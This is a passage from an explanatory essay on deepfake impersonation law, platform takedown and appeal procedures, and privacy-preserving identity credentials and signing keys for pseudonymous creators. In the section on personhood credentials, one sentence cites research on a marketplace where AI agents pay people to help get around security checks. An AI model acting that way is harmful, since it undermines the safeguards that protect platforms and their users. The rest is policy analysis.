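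Even a counter-notice that meets every requirement might not get the clip restored, because the substitute text lets the platform choose whether to restore it. A platform that does so must wait at least 14 days to keep the protection the bill offers, but has no deadline. Under copyright law, platforms that want protection from the uploader's claims must restore material between 10 and 14 business days after the counter-notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes the platform as restoring the content if nobody sues within 14 days, which is more than the substitute text guarantees the uploader.

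Platforms also have a financial incentive to remove videos. A platform that left an unauthorised replica up after a valid notice could owe $25,000 per work, or the actual damages and profits if those were higher. One that had made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per work, a limit it would reach after 150 displays. The bill sets no damages for a platform that removes a genuine video or declines to restore it.

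The performer's platform would owe only actual damages for wrongly leaving her clip up, provided it had registered a contact for notices and reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica. It could therefore check her uncut footage and leave the clip up with much less risk. If the actor sued, she would normally have to prove that the clip was a replica, since the person suing usually has the burden of proof in a civil case. To send a notice, the actor has to state only what she believes.

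The performer could also sue over a false notice. Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents something important in a notice would owe $25,000 per notice, or actual damages plus legal costs if those are higher. Failing to consider in good faith whether the material is an unauthorised replica, or whether an exception applies, counts as knowing misrepresentation. An actor who checked carefully but sent a mistaken notice would owe nothing, and the performer would bear the loss. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices.

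How much this would deter false reports depends on how often people could collect. If one malicious notice in 500 led to a $25,000 judgment, the expected cost of sending one would be $50, less than the $60 one seller charged to get an Instagram account banned. A sender who used a false name and a disposable email address would face even less risk, because the performer would first have to find him.

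### Denmark's draft and the European procedure

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a right in a person's likeness much like the one in the NO FAKES Act. In Denmark, though, the EU's Digital Services Act already governs removal. The draft amendment to Danish copyright law would require consent before anyone published a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026, if parliament approved it.

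Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of material they consider illegal. They must explain why the material is illegal, say where it is, and state that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. The platform has to decide promptly, carefully and objectively, but the Act doesn't set a fixed deadline. A notice makes the platform legally aware of illegal material only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

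That last condition would help the performer. Two women who look alike are hard to tell apart in a short clip, so merely claiming that the clip is a deepfake should not be enough. If the platform removed it anyway, she could use the Act's free complaint process and then an independent dispute body, without visiting a notary.

| Step | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft, with the EU procedure |
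|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person shown, or someone she authorises | The person copied, a representative, a parent or some record companies | Anyone may send a notice |
| What the notice must state | A good-faith belief that the image is not consensual | A good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and no exception applies | Reasons why the material is illegal, and a good-faith belief in the notice |
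| Time to remove | 48 hours | As soon as feasible | Promptly, with no fixed limit |
| How the respondent objects | No procedure in the Act | A notarised counter-notice | A free complaint, then an independent body |
| Consequence of a false notice | No specific penalty | $25,000 or more if the sender knew | Suspension of people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices |

### The dispute over satire and the Senate's delay

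The NO FAKES Act's main critics worry more about commentary on public figures than about lookalikes. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill, arguing that it would "make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech". NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove too much and burdens creators with an unworkable counter-notice.

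Supporters can answer that the bill excludes news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody from liability, unless the replica is sexually explicit. A documentary loses the exclusion if it falsely suggests that the replica is an authentic recording. Complainants must also consider the exclusions before they send a notice, or risk the $25,000 penalty. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's leading supporters, says it wouldn't threaten free speech and presents it as a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline.

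The exclusions may help a satirist too late. Suppose she posts a realistic AI video of a senator endorsing a ridiculous product, and the senator reports it. A platform is protected if it reasonably believes a video isn't a replica, but this one plainly is. If the platform leaves it up and a court later decides that it wasn't satire, the platform could owe $25,000, a risk it avoids by removing the video. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not be a defence. If the senator sued the satirist and won, she would have to pay his reasonable legal fees, but if she won, she would recover her own only if he had sued in bad faith.

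The case for the bill is also strong, because without it many people have no quick and reliable way to remove a realistic fake that isn't sexual. Senator Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who sponsors it, argues that people should decide how others use their voice and likeness when AI can make them appear to say things they never said. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures on a letter of support, and the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) states the recording industry's support. YouTube and TikTok also support the bill, although they would have to carry out the removals. TikTok welcomed a clear federal standard, but NetChoice disputes that the bill provides one, and the substitute text does preserve state digital replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025.

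EFF also opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act before it passed, warning that 48 hours was too little time to check requests and that the deadline would push platforms towards automated filters. But people can copy and share an intimate image while the platform checks the request. That justifies removing the image quickly, but not refusing to look at the uploader's evidence afterwards.

The committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026, by voice vote, which doesn't record individual positions. The sponsors called the vote unanimous in a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Roll Call reports that the Democrat Alex Padilla and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

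On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but lets any one senator block the request. Cruz objected, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports, drawing on Politico. He asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI images that President Trump shares. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object." Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee amendments. Despite the objection, the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

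Cruz contrasted the NO FAKES Act with his own law on sexually explicit images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he called the only major AI-related bill to become law in the current Congress. His law gives respondents fewer protections than the bill he blocked, though it covers a much narrower range of material, in which satire is rarer. Congress could address much of his concern about satire by extending the NO FAKES Act's protection for reasonable mistakes to platforms that reasonably believe a video is parody, and by letting the video's maker object with the same kind of electronic signature that the complainant uses.

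## Workers who use a pseudonym

A performer with a stage name may choose to lose a video rather than file a NO FAKES counter-notice, which would show her legal name to whoever reported her. Many people earn money under a name that is not on their official documents. Adult performers often use stage names to keep customers away from their homes and families. Some streamers appear only as drawn avatars that copy their movements, and their audience follows the character. Novelists use pen names to separate different kinds of books, or to write freely about people they know. A woman who has left a violent partner may sell her work online under a name he doesn't know, and a blogger may need a pseudonym to criticise a government or a religion safely. Saudi Arabia imprisoned the blogger Raif Badawi, and attackers in Bangladesh have murdered secular activists.

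Suppose a streamer named Anna Nowak performs as Juniper Vale. A stranger copies her avatar and voice, opens a second channel and reports hers as the copy. The platform asks both of them for a passport. Both passports are genuine, but neither shows the name Juniper Vale, the only name the viewers know. The stranger can pass this check as easily as she can, so passing it is almost no evidence of who runs the original channel. She needs proof of continuity, meaning evidence that she is the same person who has been performing as Juniper Vale all along.

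Her passport would help if the platform already had a record linking Anna Nowak to the channel, perhaps because it had been paying her for three years. The stranger could not match that record. Asking for a passport may also scare off some fraudsters, who don't want to be traced. But it scares off people in hiding too, so a platform can't infer much from a refusal.

### Facebook's real-name policy

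For years Facebook required people to use the name on their credit card, driving licence or student ID. The company argued that users should know whom they were connecting with. In August 2012 it estimated that more than 83 million accounts were fake.

Facebook suspended some people who were using their legal names. It locked out Hiroko Yoda in 2008, apparently because her surname, a common one in Japan, is also the name of a Star Wars character. Dana Lone Hill, who is Lakota, had to send personal documents and wait a week to get back in. Lance Brown Eyes, who is Oglala, also sent proof, and Facebook restored his account under the name "Lance Brown".

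In 2014 an anonymous person began reporting drag queens' stage names as fake, and Facebook suspended the accounts. Showing a driving licence would only have confirmed the accusation, because Facebook was checking whether the profile showed a legal name, not whether the performer had deceived anyone. Audiences knew the performers only by their stage names.

Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, apologised that October. According to Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, Facebook then began accepting more casual documents, such as mail, school records, transit cards and library cards. A performer can receive mail under her stage name, so such documents come closer to showing what people call her, though they are also easier to fake. They also spare her a legal name change, which can cost almost $1,000 in Philadelphia. But the drag performer Lil Miss Hot Mess told Billy Penn that at least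 one person a month still came to her after losing access to Facebook.

In December 2015 Facebook announced that anyone reporting a fake name would have to give specifics, which moved some of the burden of producing evidence to the person making the report. Users could also explain a special circumstance, such as being transgender or having a stalker, but Facebook would still verify their legal identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the most vulnerable users would have to disclose intimate details to the company to keep them from everyone else.

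In January 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook's real-name clause was invalid in the cases of two users whom Facebook had blocked over their profile names. German law required online services to allow pseudonyms where this was technically possible and reasonable. The ruling applied to users who had joined before May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The court did not decide whether the clause was valid for people who joined later.

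The judges accepted that Facebook could reasonably ask privately for a real name at registration, as long as the user could then appear under a pseudonym. That arrangement would give Juniper Vale's platform the record it needs to tell her from the stranger, without showing her name to viewers. It would also create a file linking her two names, which someone could steal.

### What Instagram asked of Ashley Suarez

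Ashley Suarez works under her own name. Her videos reappeared on Instagram with another woman's face, posted by an impostor using the pseudonym "Elizabeth Reid". The dispute depended on who had the right to complain, a problem that pseudonymous workers also face when they ask somebody else to complain for them.

*Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that Suarez first found her content with a stranger's face on it about three years earlier. She reported it to Instagram and the police, but neither solved the problem, and she deleted her own accounts. A few weeks later she hired Takedowns.AI, which searches the internet for copies of its clients' images and asks platforms to remove them.

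When Takedowns.AI complained to Instagram, Instagram replied that it was "not clear you are the rights owner" or that the company had permission to act for Suarez. It said Suarez could send a new report from her own email address, or Takedowns.AI could reply with documents showing its authority. Takedowns.AI followed the instructions and got the same message again.

The first reply was reasonable, because otherwise a ban-for-hire seller could claim to represent anyone. Repeating it without explaining what was missing gave Suarez no way to meet the burden of proof, and the copy stayed up by default. Her email address should have been fairly good evidence if it was the one she used for her Instagram account. A pseudonymous creator could provide the same evidence without showing a passport.

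Takedowns.AI then threatened the impostor with legal action, and the account was gone a few days later. The threat worked where a complaint had failed, which is worrying because fraudsters can send threats too. A performer who hides her legal name might delete her genuine account to avoid a court case that could reveal her name.

Suarez and her family paid the company between $2,000 and $3,000 a month. They went into debt before agreeing to a discounted two-year contract in 2023. Another client, Carolina Samani, complained through Takedowns.AI for months about an account that had put a new face on her content and attracted 210,000 followers. Instagram did not remove it until Sternlicht was investigating. Copying can pay well. One anonymous forum user claimed to have made more than $100,000 from face swaps in the first months of 2024.

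By June 2024, Takedowns.AI found platforms more willing to act, though Instagram generally removed only the offending post, not the account. Two years later, TikTok and Instagram acted against AI influencers that appeared to copy Black women's content, so putting a different face on copied content no longer always protects the person who copied it.

US law has changed less. Even for intimate images, Suarez might struggle to show under the TAKE IT DOWN Act that she was identifiable in a picture with another woman's face. The NO FAKES bill provides for a sworn declaration by representatives, which might have answered Instagram's question in one message, but her videos with a new face might not count as replicas of her.

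### Creators who lost their accounts

Carolina Are, a researcher who has lost accounts herself, studies how Instagram and TikTok treat people who post about sex, nudity or activism. *The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023) reports the results of a three-month anonymous survey with open-ended questions. Of the 123 participants, 41 gave full, detailed answers.

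Are's survey recruited people through her own social media accounts, which had more than 350,000 followers, and the adult industry news site XBIZ also publicised it. Sex workers were therefore overrepresented. Instagram labelled the survey link dangerous, which probably kept some people away. The survey was meant for people who had experienced both negative comments and a removal. It is good evidence of what losing an account can do to someone, but it can't show how often platforms remove accounts by mistake.

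Are (2024) interviewed 12 creators in the UK, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the United States for *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content*. She found that transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers when they tried to recover accounts. Her earlier study of malicious reports, Are (2023), also used 12 interviews in the same five countries, so the two studies may rest on the same evidence.

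A public comment to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes what went wrong. Its author is almost certainly Are, since it cites her studies as the writer's own. Some participants said the appeal button led to a blank page. Others sent identity documents and were told these weren't valid. This particularly affected transgender people and sex workers, because the name or gender on their documents didn't match their accounts.

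The participants who got their accounts back said they had succeeded only with help from journalists who wrote about them or acquaintances with contacts at Meta. Those without such connections turned to self-described hackers, who claimed to work inside Meta and quoted fees of about $2,000. Athenia Rodney also recovered her accounts in 2026 after the New York Times intervened. A creator with a secret identity would find it harder to get a journalist's help, because the journalist will want to know who she is and may want to publish it.

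The comment also asks Meta to give users a record of their violations that they can keep outside the platform. Meta often removes accounts again for content that the owner has already successfully appealed, so the owner needs case numbers and evidence to show that she won the earlier appeal. Such a record could have helped the Indianapolis lawyer Mark Zuckerberg.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers for posting threats against a journalist, and the board agreed with Meta's decision. The case did not involve impersonation, but Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so she needed the same kind of connections as Are's participants.

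More than 750 people and organisations sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms. Many did not understand why they had lost their accounts, and some had opened new ones just to buy Meta's paid support but still got no meaningful help. The board concluded that an appeal isn't effective if the company puts the decision through the same automated process again. It wants users to be able to explain their side in writing, and humans to review borderline cases. A pseudonymous performer could then explain why her passport shows another name. The board called these principles and made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Its charter still doesn't let it hear individual users' complaints about lost accounts.

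A newer case, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), is more closely related to the problem of names. It concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. The account had posted nothing else. Meta told the board that it sometimes disables an account because of a single element, such as its name or picture. The board's decision could also affect performers whose stage names look suspicious to a reviewer who knows nothing else about them.

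### Freelance writers after "Margaux Blanchard"

Freelance journalists often work for editors who have never met them. In August 2025, Tobitt revealed in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that several publications had run features by a "Margaux Blanchard" that appeared to be AI-generated fiction. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles by AI* reported that the byline had appeared in six US and UK publications.

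Wired published a feature by Blanchard about couples who married in online spaces such as Minecraft. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reports that the magazine became suspicious when the writer asked for an unusual method of payment. The Mill found no trace online of the people quoted in the article. Wired later admitted that the piece had not had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, Press Gazette reported. Business Insider later removed first-person pieces by other authors too, and an editor at City AM traced another fake freelancer to Nairobi. Someone also seems to have impersonated Blanchard, through an X account that protested the writer's innocence. The person behind the account gave their name as Andrew Frelon.

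Business Insider said it had "bolstered verification protocols", according to The Post Millennial, and Wired said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Neither statement describes the checks, so we can't tell who they exclude. I know of no count of honest freelancers who lost work because of them.

Some plausible checks for invented writers would also exclude honest ones. Imagine that 1,000 freelancers pitch to a magazine and 40 are invented. If 60% of the invented writers and 5% of the honest ones ask for an unusual form of payment, an editor who rejects everyone who asks will turn away 24 invented writers and 48 honest ones. The honest ones might include an exile with family still in their home country, or someone whose violent husband can see her bank account.

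An editor mainly needs to know whether a reporter's interviews took place, and a passport check can't establish that. Whoever wrote as Blanchard may well have had a genuine passport, and a person using their real name can still invent a wedding in Minecraft. A reporter with a pen name can supply recordings and her sources' phone numbers, and a fact-checker can call the sources. Jacob Furedi, an editor who spoke to Press Gazette about Blanchard, thought she might get away with an opinion piece. But if a story involves "going to a place and speaking to people," he said, "you can't fake that." He may be too confident, since AI can now fake a recording, but it is still difficult to fake a call to a source whom the editor finds independently.

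This works less well for personal essays, the kind Business Insider removed. A woman writing under a pen name about leaving an abusive marriage may have no source whom an editor can safely call. The editor could learn her identity in confidence and publish the essay under the pen name, but would then have to keep her identity secure.

### What a demand for identification can cost

The first harm is exclusion. Are's participants sent Meta genuine documents, and Meta rejected them. Others never appeal because they don't want to send a passport. Platforms' published figures include neither group. Meta could estimate part of the problem by sampling rejected documents and checking how often the name differed from the one on the account. People who gave up without sending anything would be harder to find.

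A respondent may also have to reveal her name to the person attacking her. Under US copyright law, a counter-notice includes the uploader's name, address and phone number, and the platform forwards it to the complainant. In 2019 YouTube sued a Nebraska man, accusing him of filing false copyright claims against people who made Minecraft videos. One target had sent a counter-notice with his address, and soon afterwards someone made a false emergency call that brought police to his home. YouTube suspected a connection. The Nebraska man later admitted filing false claims, but not making the call. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to give complainants a pseudonymous worker's address automatically.

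Keeping the document private reduces that danger, but whoever stores it can be hacked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had compromised an outside customer-service firm and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of the users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The main risk for most people is identity theft. For a performer in hiding, a photograph of her licence next to her username could tell a stalker where she lives, and replacing the licence would not undo that.

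Lost income is the best documented harm, although most of the evidence is self-reported. One participant in Are and Briggs' survey had earned more than 8,000 a month from the subscription site OnlyFans with the help of an Instagram or TikTok following. After losing the account and rebuilding, the participant felt lucky to make more than 3,000. A photographer's income fell from several thousand a month to nearly nothing, partly because of the pandemic. maedbjoy, who runs Sexquisite, a performing arts company for sex workers, writes that Instagram permanently deleted the company's account at 26,000 followers despite a paid Meta subscription. These creators lost money because they lost accounts, but few of them explain whether an identity check played any part.

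Pseudonymous workers can also lose money when they are the ones reporting an impostor. In Huck's *How sex workers are fighting back against online deplatforming*, the sex educator Reed Amber says she always struggles to get impostor accounts removed, while her own educational posts often disappear. An impostor who uses her name can sell to her customers until the dispute ends.

### Why platforms still ask for legal identification

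Someone can prove that she has run an account for ten years without proving that she is an adult. A passport shows a date of birth, so platforms that sell explicit material have a good reason to ask for one, apart from the identity records that producers must keep. If a user posts a video of someone who never agreed to it, the police or the victim will need to know more than his username.

Without reliable checks, platforms may remove more content. Meta's policy, as quoted in the Oversight Board's decision, is to take down sexual images by default, in case they show someone who is underage or never consented. A performer may be better off on a site that checks her licence and lets her work than on one that checks nothing and removes her.

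The protection an identity check gives depends on what the platform compares. OnlyFans requires creators to upload a driving licence and checks that it matches the person in their content, according to Sternlicht. This links the age on the licence to the person in the video, while subscribers still see only a stage name. Fanvue, a competitor, also required a licence in 2024, but hackers on a forum claimed that it did not compare the photograph with the creator. If they were right, Fanvue was collecting sensitive documents without checking who appeared in the videos, and a thief could have used an adult's licence to open an account and post videos of somebody else, perhaps a child.

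To judge whether such checks are justified, outsiders would need to know how many minors and stolen videos the checks stop, how many adults abandon the process, and how long the platform keeps the images. A site that has to confirm only that a user is over 18 could record the result and delete the photograph, so that a later break-in would expose much less. A site that must keep records of its performers could instead store those records separately from usernames and messages.

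Even a careful check of the account holder doesn't protect the other people in a video. A man can pass the check with his own licence and then upload a video of a former girlfriend who never agreed to its publication. To protect her, the platform has to require evidence that she is an adult and has consented before it publishes the video.

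## Credentials that prove something without giving a name

A passport gives a website much more information than it usually needs. A site that only has to check that a user isn't a program doesn't need her name, and a pseudonymous performer has good reason not to give it. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves and keep the rest private.

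*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that lets people prove they are real without giving their names. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the person must be able to use it on different sites under pseudonyms that nobody can link, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

### How one credential produces many pseudonyms

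Suppose Anna Nowak, the streamer who performs as Juniper Vale, wants a personhood credential. She shows her passport to an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that nobody has already used that passport to get a credential. Her phone then creates a matching pair of very long numbers, called keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones. The issuer has to record that her passport has been used, but it doesn't need to record which key is hers.

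When she joins a site, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. It is a little like a club where every member's key opens the same front door, so opening it shows that a person has a key but not whose key it is.

Her phone also combines her private key with the site's name to calculate a code. The same key and site always give the same code, so the site can tell if she tries to open a second account. A music site might get 7F3A and a forum C21D, and neither can work out her key from its code or tell from the codes that both accounts are hers. But they can link the accounts if she gives both sites the same email address.

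Issuers can check passports, scan a part of the body such as the iris, or accept people whom existing holders vouch for. Each method has gaps. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a figure Adler and colleagues cite. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but a person with several separate circles of friends could get a credential through each.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers. With only one, anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. If a site accepts three issuers, one person might open three accounts, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of giving users a choice.

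### The EU wallet and its pseudonyms

EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a government-issued credential and can store documents such as a driving licence. Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web* that the wallet must also generate a separate pseudonym for each organisation that requests one. Juniper Vale could use a pseudonym to log in to a platform without giving her legal name.

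The rules don't limit users to one pseudonym per platform, and the current technical design lets them hold several and delete them. This helps a novelist who wants to keep two pen names apart, but a banned impostor could also delete a pseudonym and return under another. To counter troll farms, the European Commission has discussed a type of pseudonym that would limit each person to a set number of identities, but current wallets don't support it.

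Critics also question how private the pseudonyms are. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (Sitouah, Esposito and Bruschi, 2026) cites a warning from Kutylowski and colleagues that privileged bodies could trace the pseudonyms, exposing whistleblowers to retaliation. The warning concerns methods suggested in the wallet's technical framework, which isn't legally binding, so governments could choose stronger ones. Digital rights groups fear that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

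Few Europeans can use a wallet yet. Countries must provide one by December 24, 2026, but *EU digital wallet* (Euronews, 2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on January 2 with around 40 partners, according to *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (Liang, 2026). Latvia expects to follow in the first half of 2027. Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

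Disagreement over the technical rules may explain some of the delay. At a meeting in May, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and other countries found "fundamental problems" with a draft from the Commission, according to minutes seen by Euractiv. A more positive assessment, published by the Council of the EU, rates the wallet as the only one of 42 digital policy recommendations to have made significant progress, and notes that every member state is developing one. Both accounts can be right, because developing a wallet is much easier than delivering it.

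### Using the wallet without registering every site

From December 24, only organisations registered under EU rules may request information from a wallet. Many small sites probably won't register. Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and give the user's browser a fixed number of anonymous tokens, which other sites can accept without registering.

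The browser picks a random number for each token and disguises it before sending it to the issuer. The issuer signs it without seeing the number, as if signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser then removes the disguise and keeps the signed number. A site can check the signature, but the issuer can't recognise the token when the user uses it, even if the site shares its records with the issuer.

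Tokens expire after a set period, and a site accepts each one only once. If a site accepts two issuers and each gives a person 20 tokens per period, that person can start at most 40 sessions there before the tokens expire. This limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer. Current wallets don't enforce the one-pseudonym rule.

The tokens can keep out programs that nobody vouches for, but they are of little use in an impersonation dispute. Because each token looks unrelated to the last, a site can't tell whether today's visitor opened the account two years ago, or whether it banned her yesterday. Porcelli describes a better version that gives each person one pseudonym per site in each period. A site could then refuse a banned visitor until the period ended and her pseudonym changed, but it still couldn't tell who opened an account two years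 ago. This version also needs features that no wallet has released.

Even then, people without a wallet couldn't prove they are human, so they couldn't take part. This would exclude residents of countries outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device.

A government could also revoke someone's wallet credential. That person could use their existing tokens until those expired, but couldn't get more. This is a serious risk for a blogger who criticises her government, because she could lose access to every participating site even if none of them accused her of anything. In the current version, a government with the issuer's records could also learn that she holds tokens, but not which sites she visits.

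### World ID's iris scans

World ID is already in use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb photographs people's faces and irises to check that they are human and haven't enrolled before. By World's own count, it has verified about 18 million people. Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, thank a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing ideas but don't endorse World ID.

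World announced deals with Zoom and the dating app Tinder in April 2026. In October it opened its Zoom tool to all of Zoom's business customers and offered to put Orbs in their offices. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the tool compares a new selfie of the participant, frames from the video call, and the Orb's photograph of her, which she keeps on her phone. If they match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge.

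Checking a person's face against the Orb's photograph goes further than proof of personhood. A fraudster who uses AI to copy a finance director's face should fail, because the Orb photographed the fraudster's real face. He would pass with his own face, but the badge doesn't give a name, so it wouldn't show that he was the finance director. Colleagues who recognize the director's face and see the badge can be fairly confident they are talking to the director, but a new client who has never seen the director can't.

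One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. If the software doesn't compare the faces again in that time, someone who takes over the account might get the badge too.

World also offers banks proof-of-human tools, including a way to verify AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Torpey notes that World had not named any bank as a customer.

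Regulators have raised two main objections. The first is that World paid people in its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to have their eyes scanned. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that this had induced people to consent, and ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. That October the Philippine privacy regulator called the payments "undue influence" and told the company to stop. The second objection is that World collects too much data. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, calling the face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

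Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project, though Adler and colleagues note that some countries later lifted their restrictions. Keeping the photograph on the user's phone makes a leak from a central database less likely, but it resolves neither objection. The office Orbs may raise the consent question again, since an employee may find it harder to refuse her boss than to turn down an offer of cryptocurrency.

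### An impostor is also a person

The stranger who copied Juniper Vale's channel can get a personhood credential as easily as Juniper can. Suppose 95% of genuine performers and 90% of impostors have one. If a platform thinks there is a 70% chance that a reported account belongs to an impostor, learning that the account holder has a credential lowers that chance only to 69%. X's test for suspected bots has the same weakness, because a human impostor can pass it with her own face.

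Personhood credentials are much better at limiting mass fakes. Suppose a fraudster wants 600 accounts on a site that accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. He can open three himself, one with each issuer, but he needs 199 other people to open the rest. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include getting around security checks. He could pay all 199 people at that price for nearly $5,000, which would stop a prankster but perhaps not someone running a profitable scam.

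People have sold access to their credentials before. Idena, an earlier system, tested whether its users were human by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. Some users then let others control their accounts for money. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire quickly or that issuers regularly check who holds them. This should help against thieves, who can't easily repeat the original check. It does less to prevent lending, because a willing lender can take the new check herself and return the credential to the borrower. Limiting how many accounts each credential can open at least limits how many she can sell.

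Adler and colleagues recognise that a service for making digital replicas can't use a personhood credential to check that a user is copying her own face. They expect the credential to help after the service catches an impostor, because the service can ban it and refuse new accounts from the same person. That could have spared Murphy Campbell some trouble if the person behind the fake songs had needed a credential for each new artist profile.

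The same ban would be harder on someone removed by mistake. Today, a wrongly banned performer can open another account and start rebuilding, but if the site has blocked her credential, she may be locked out for good. The site should therefore demand stronger evidence before banning a credential than before removing a single account.

### Two people who both claim to be Juniper Vale

The platform needs proof of continuity to tell Juniper from the stranger, and a signing key can provide it. Like a personhood credential, the key has a private half and a public half, but with a signing key the platform knows which public half belongs to the account.

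Juniper opens her channel in March 2024, and her phone creates a signing key. The platform stores the public half with the date. In March 2026 the stranger opens a copy of the channel, registers her own key, and reports Juniper. The stranger claims that she started the original channel and that Juniper stole it.

The platform sends both women a new random message and asks them to sign it with the key from 2024. Each phone uses its private key to compute a signature for the message, and the platform checks the signature against the stored public key. The stranger can sign with her own 2026 key, but that proves only that she controls the copy.

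The message has to be new, or the stranger could reuse a signature she had seen before. It should also name the platform and the dispute. Otherwise, she could forward it to Juniper as part of a fake sponsorship offer and pass on the signature Juniper sent back.

How much the platform learns depends on how often owners lose their keys and how often thieves steal them. Suppose 95% of real owners still have their key, an impostor has a 2% chance of having it, and neither event affects the other. Because Juniper is the person who was reported, the platform starts by assuming a 70% chance that Juniper is the impostor.

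| Who can sign with the 2024 key | Probability that Juniper is the impostor |
|---|---|
| Only Juniper | 0.25% |
| Only the stranger | 99.95% |
| Both | 70% |
| Neither | 70% |

If only Juniper can sign, the dispute over the channel is effectively settled, and she hasn't had to show anyone a passport. If both can sign, someone has copied the key, but the signatures don't show who copied it. If neither can sign, the test hasn't helped the platform decide between them, and it shouldn't treat Juniper's failure as an admission when the stranger has failed the same test.

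### What the signature doesn't settle

A stolen key works as well for the thief as for the owner. If the stranger had taken Juniper's only copy, only the stranger could sign, and the platform would be almost certain of the wrong answer. The 2% in the example is a guess, and it would be far too low if the stranger were a former partner who knew the code to Juniper's phone. Before it treats a signature as final, the platform should look for signs of theft, such as a login from a new device the day before the dispute.

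The key's owner may also have agreed to give it to someone else. If Juniper had sold the channel in 2025 and given the buyer her key, the buyer could sign, although viewers would be watching someone else. An assistant or an AI agent with access to the key could sign too. The signature shows that the signer controls the key now, and the platform has to infer from this who has been using it.

An impersonator may also register first. Suppose Juniper had been building her audience on another site since 2022, and the stranger joined this platform in her name in 2024, before she did. The stranger would hold the platform's oldest Juniper Vale key. Murphy Campbell had much the same problem when someone else registered her recordings with Content ID. Juniper would need evidence from outside the platform. If she had published a public key on her own website in 2022, and an independent archive had saved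 the page, she could sign the message with the matching private key.

A genuine signature from the owner of the oldest account doesn't show who made the work on it. A stranger could register a key and spend two years posting drawings taken from an artist on another site. She would have strong proof that she had run the account from the start, but none that she had drawn anything. Signing each drawing, as content credentials allow, wouldn't help, because she could sign stolen files too. To show that the drawings were stolen, the artist would need sketches, layered project files or earlier dated posts.

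### When the key is gone

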